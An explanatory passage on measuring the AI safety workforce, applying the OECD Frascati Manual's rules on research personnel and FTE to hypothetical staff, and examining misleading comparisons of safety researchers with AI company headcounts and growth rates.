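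### How official statistics count research staff

Statistical offices have dealt with similar questions since 1963, when national experts met OECD at a villa in Frascati, Italy, and produced the first *Frascati Manual*. The current edition sorts research personnel into three groups:

- Researchers conceive or create new knowledge.
- Technicians carry out scientific and technical tasks, normally under a researcher's supervision.
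- Other supporting staff include the administrators, secretaries and craftspeople who take part in research projects or work directly for them.

A person's tasks on a project determine whether they are a researcher or a technician, regardless of job title, degree or seniority. An engineer who only programs experiments that a colleague designed is a technician, even if their job title is "research scientist". A manager who plans the scientific side of other people's research is a researcher. McAleese uses "researcher" more loosely, so readers can't divide the 277 technical researchers in the 2022 table this way.

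The OECD's headcount leaves out people whose support is indirect, such as cleaners, security guards, canteen workers, and staff in central finance, personnel and computing departments, even if research would soon stop without them. But it counts their wages as research spending, under "other current costs". Official statistics therefore combine a fairly narrow headcount with a wider budget, where growing overheads show up. McAleese's and Hilton's headcounts have no matching budget.

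The manual defines a person's FTE as the time they spent on research during the year, divided by normal working time. Nobody can count as more than one FTE, however long their hours. People who spend less than a tenth of the year on research, or about 20 working days, are normally left out. If the nonprofit had no finance officer, its fourteen technical researchers would count as 12.6 FTE, so this measure would show the lost research time that a headcount misses. McAleese used a rougher rule in 2022, counting each part-time employee at Epoch AI as about half a full-time one.

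Among trainees, the OECD manual counts doctoral students who are paid to do research at the host institution, and some master's students. By the same reasoning, the nonprofit's ten summer fellows would count if it paid them to work on its research. If the programme lasts ten weeks, each fellow works 50 days, or a quarter of the manual's rough 200-day year. Together they add 2.5 FTE, whereas other rules would count them as zero or ten people.

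A research count on these rules would differ from a technical-only count. The OECD includes research that gives policymakers a thorough understanding of a social or economic question, so many governance researchers would qualify. It excludes routine testing but includes developing new tests. McAleese's 2025 technical table lists 100 FTE, about a sixth of the active technical total, at AISI, METR and Apollo Research, which are labelled as evaluators of AI models. The research count would exclude any staff there who mostly run established tests on each new model, although they do technical safety work.

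### Applying the manual to four jobs

| Job | Research personnel? | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fellowship manager | Often | Whether the manager directly supports research projects or only runs training |
| Grantmaker | No | Raising, managing and distributing research grants is not research |
| Finance officer | Usually not | Whether the officer works for one research team or the whole organisation |
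| Lobbyist | No | Close support for policy and legislation is not research |

A fellowship manager counts as supporting staff if they arrange computing time and budgets for the fellows' projects, as a researcher if they help plan the experiments, and not at all if the programme only teaches existing material. Deciding which applies requires knowing what the manager does all week, which a team page rarely shows.

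Whether the finance officer is counted depends on how the organisation is arranged. If a research team with its own accountant joins a larger institute and the accountant moves to the central finance office, the accountant drops out of the count while doing much the same work.

Grantmakers are easier to classify. Even a grantmaker who thinks of a research project and finds someone to lead it is still distributing grants, unless the grantmaker then joins the project.

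Under the manual's rules, the imagined nonprofit would have at most 17 FTE before adding any fellows: the fourteen technical researchers, the policy analyst, the fellowship manager, and the director if that job consists of planning research. A count of all direct workers also came to 17, but it included the lobbyist and the communications officer instead of the fellowship manager and the director. Two counters could therefore publish the same total while disagreeing about whether to include four of the nonprofit's 20 staff.

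The OECD manual excludes lobbyists because lobbying isn't research. That doesn't settle whether they belong in the AI safety workforce, since lobbying could still make AI safer. Using the manual to exclude advocates assumes that AI safety is a branch of research. A count of cancer researchers similarly leaves out nurses and anti-smoking campaigners, although they also work to reduce deaths from cancer.

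### Comparing safety staff with AI company staff

People often compare the safety workforce with the capabilities workforce, which works to make AI more powerful. The comparison is misleading if it counts only researchers on one side and all of a company's employees on the other.

A LessWrong comment on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* shows how easily this happens. The commenter thought that technical safety work, which McAleese estimated was growing at 21% a year, was growing more slowly than capabilities work. The commenter cited Todd's article on AGI, which reported that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine-learning papers had roughly doubled every two years. From these figures, the commenter estimated that the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40% a year.

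OpenAI's growth was about 78% a year over four years, whereas tripling in four years is 32% a year and doubling every two years is 41%. The commenter therefore probably gave more weight to the other evidence. But the company figures cover all employees, including salespeople, lawyers and the companies' own safety researchers, while McAleese's rate covers only technical safety staff. In the current version of the article, 80,000 Hours warns that it is hard to separate people who advance capabilities from those who sell the product or do other machine-learning research.

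Growth rates can differ greatly depending on which staff are counted. If a company grows from 300 to 3,000 employees in four years while its capabilities researchers increase from 150 to 600, its total staff grows by 78% a year but its capabilities research staff by only 41%.

OpenAI's later plans would make total headcount an even poorer guide to how many people are making its models stronger. Reuters' *OpenAI to Double Workforce to 8,000 by End of 2026* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000, with most of the new staff in product development, engineering, research and sales. That would be a 78% increase within the year. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) linked the plan to a push to sell AI products to businesses.

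The growth rate for safety is also uncertain. McAleese's 21% comes from a model that makes recent growth look slower, while the totals from the 2022 and 2025 counts imply about 30% a year. That is at the bottom of the commenter's range for capabilities, so the two fields may have grown at similar rates. The commenter could still be right, but showing it would require comparing researchers with researchers, or papers with papers.

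Comparisons of size have the same problem. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* compares about seven researchers on one OpenAI alignment team with about 400 people in the whole company, or about 57 employees for each researcher. Counting the 20 technical safety researchers McAleese listed at OpenAI in 2022 instead lowers the ratio to 20 to one. If half of the 400 did research of some kind, including those 20, there were nine other researchers for each safety researcher.

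The same essay gives a ratio of about 300 to one for the whole field, based on 300 technical safety researchers and at least 100,000 people researching machine learning or AI. This at least compares researchers with researchers, but many of the 100,000 presumably work on narrow applications that do little to advance the most powerful systems. Todd used a similar figure for capabilities researchers in 2022. McAleese thought the real number was far lower, because only people who advance the state of the art should count. If a tenth of the 100,000 meet that standard, the ratio falls to about 33 to one.

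Comparing total staff on both sides is also reasonable. Salespeople at an AI company bring in money for chips and researchers, much as grantmakers and finance officers keep safety research going. But both sides then need a wide count. Palazzolo (2026), in *OpenAI*, put the company's staff at roughly 4,500 in July. That is more than seven times McAleese's 600 technical FTE, but the 600 excludes most of the people who do equivalent support work for safety groups, such as recruiting and accounting.

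Comparisons with other fields can mix different kinds of staff, as with the Nature Conservancy. One reader of McAleese's 2025 study compared its totals with the UK's 690,900 FTE in green jobs, and another objected that the green jobs aren't research jobs. McAleese suggested comparing AI safety with large scientific projects instead, using estimates from ChatGPT. ITER, an international fusion experiment, has about 2,000 engineers and scientists among roughly 5,000 FTE. McAleese's 600 technical FTE are equal to 30% of ITER's engineers and scientists, and the full 1,100 are equal to 22% of its total staff. Comparing all 1,100 with only ITER's engineers and scientists would make AI safety look more than half the size of ITER.
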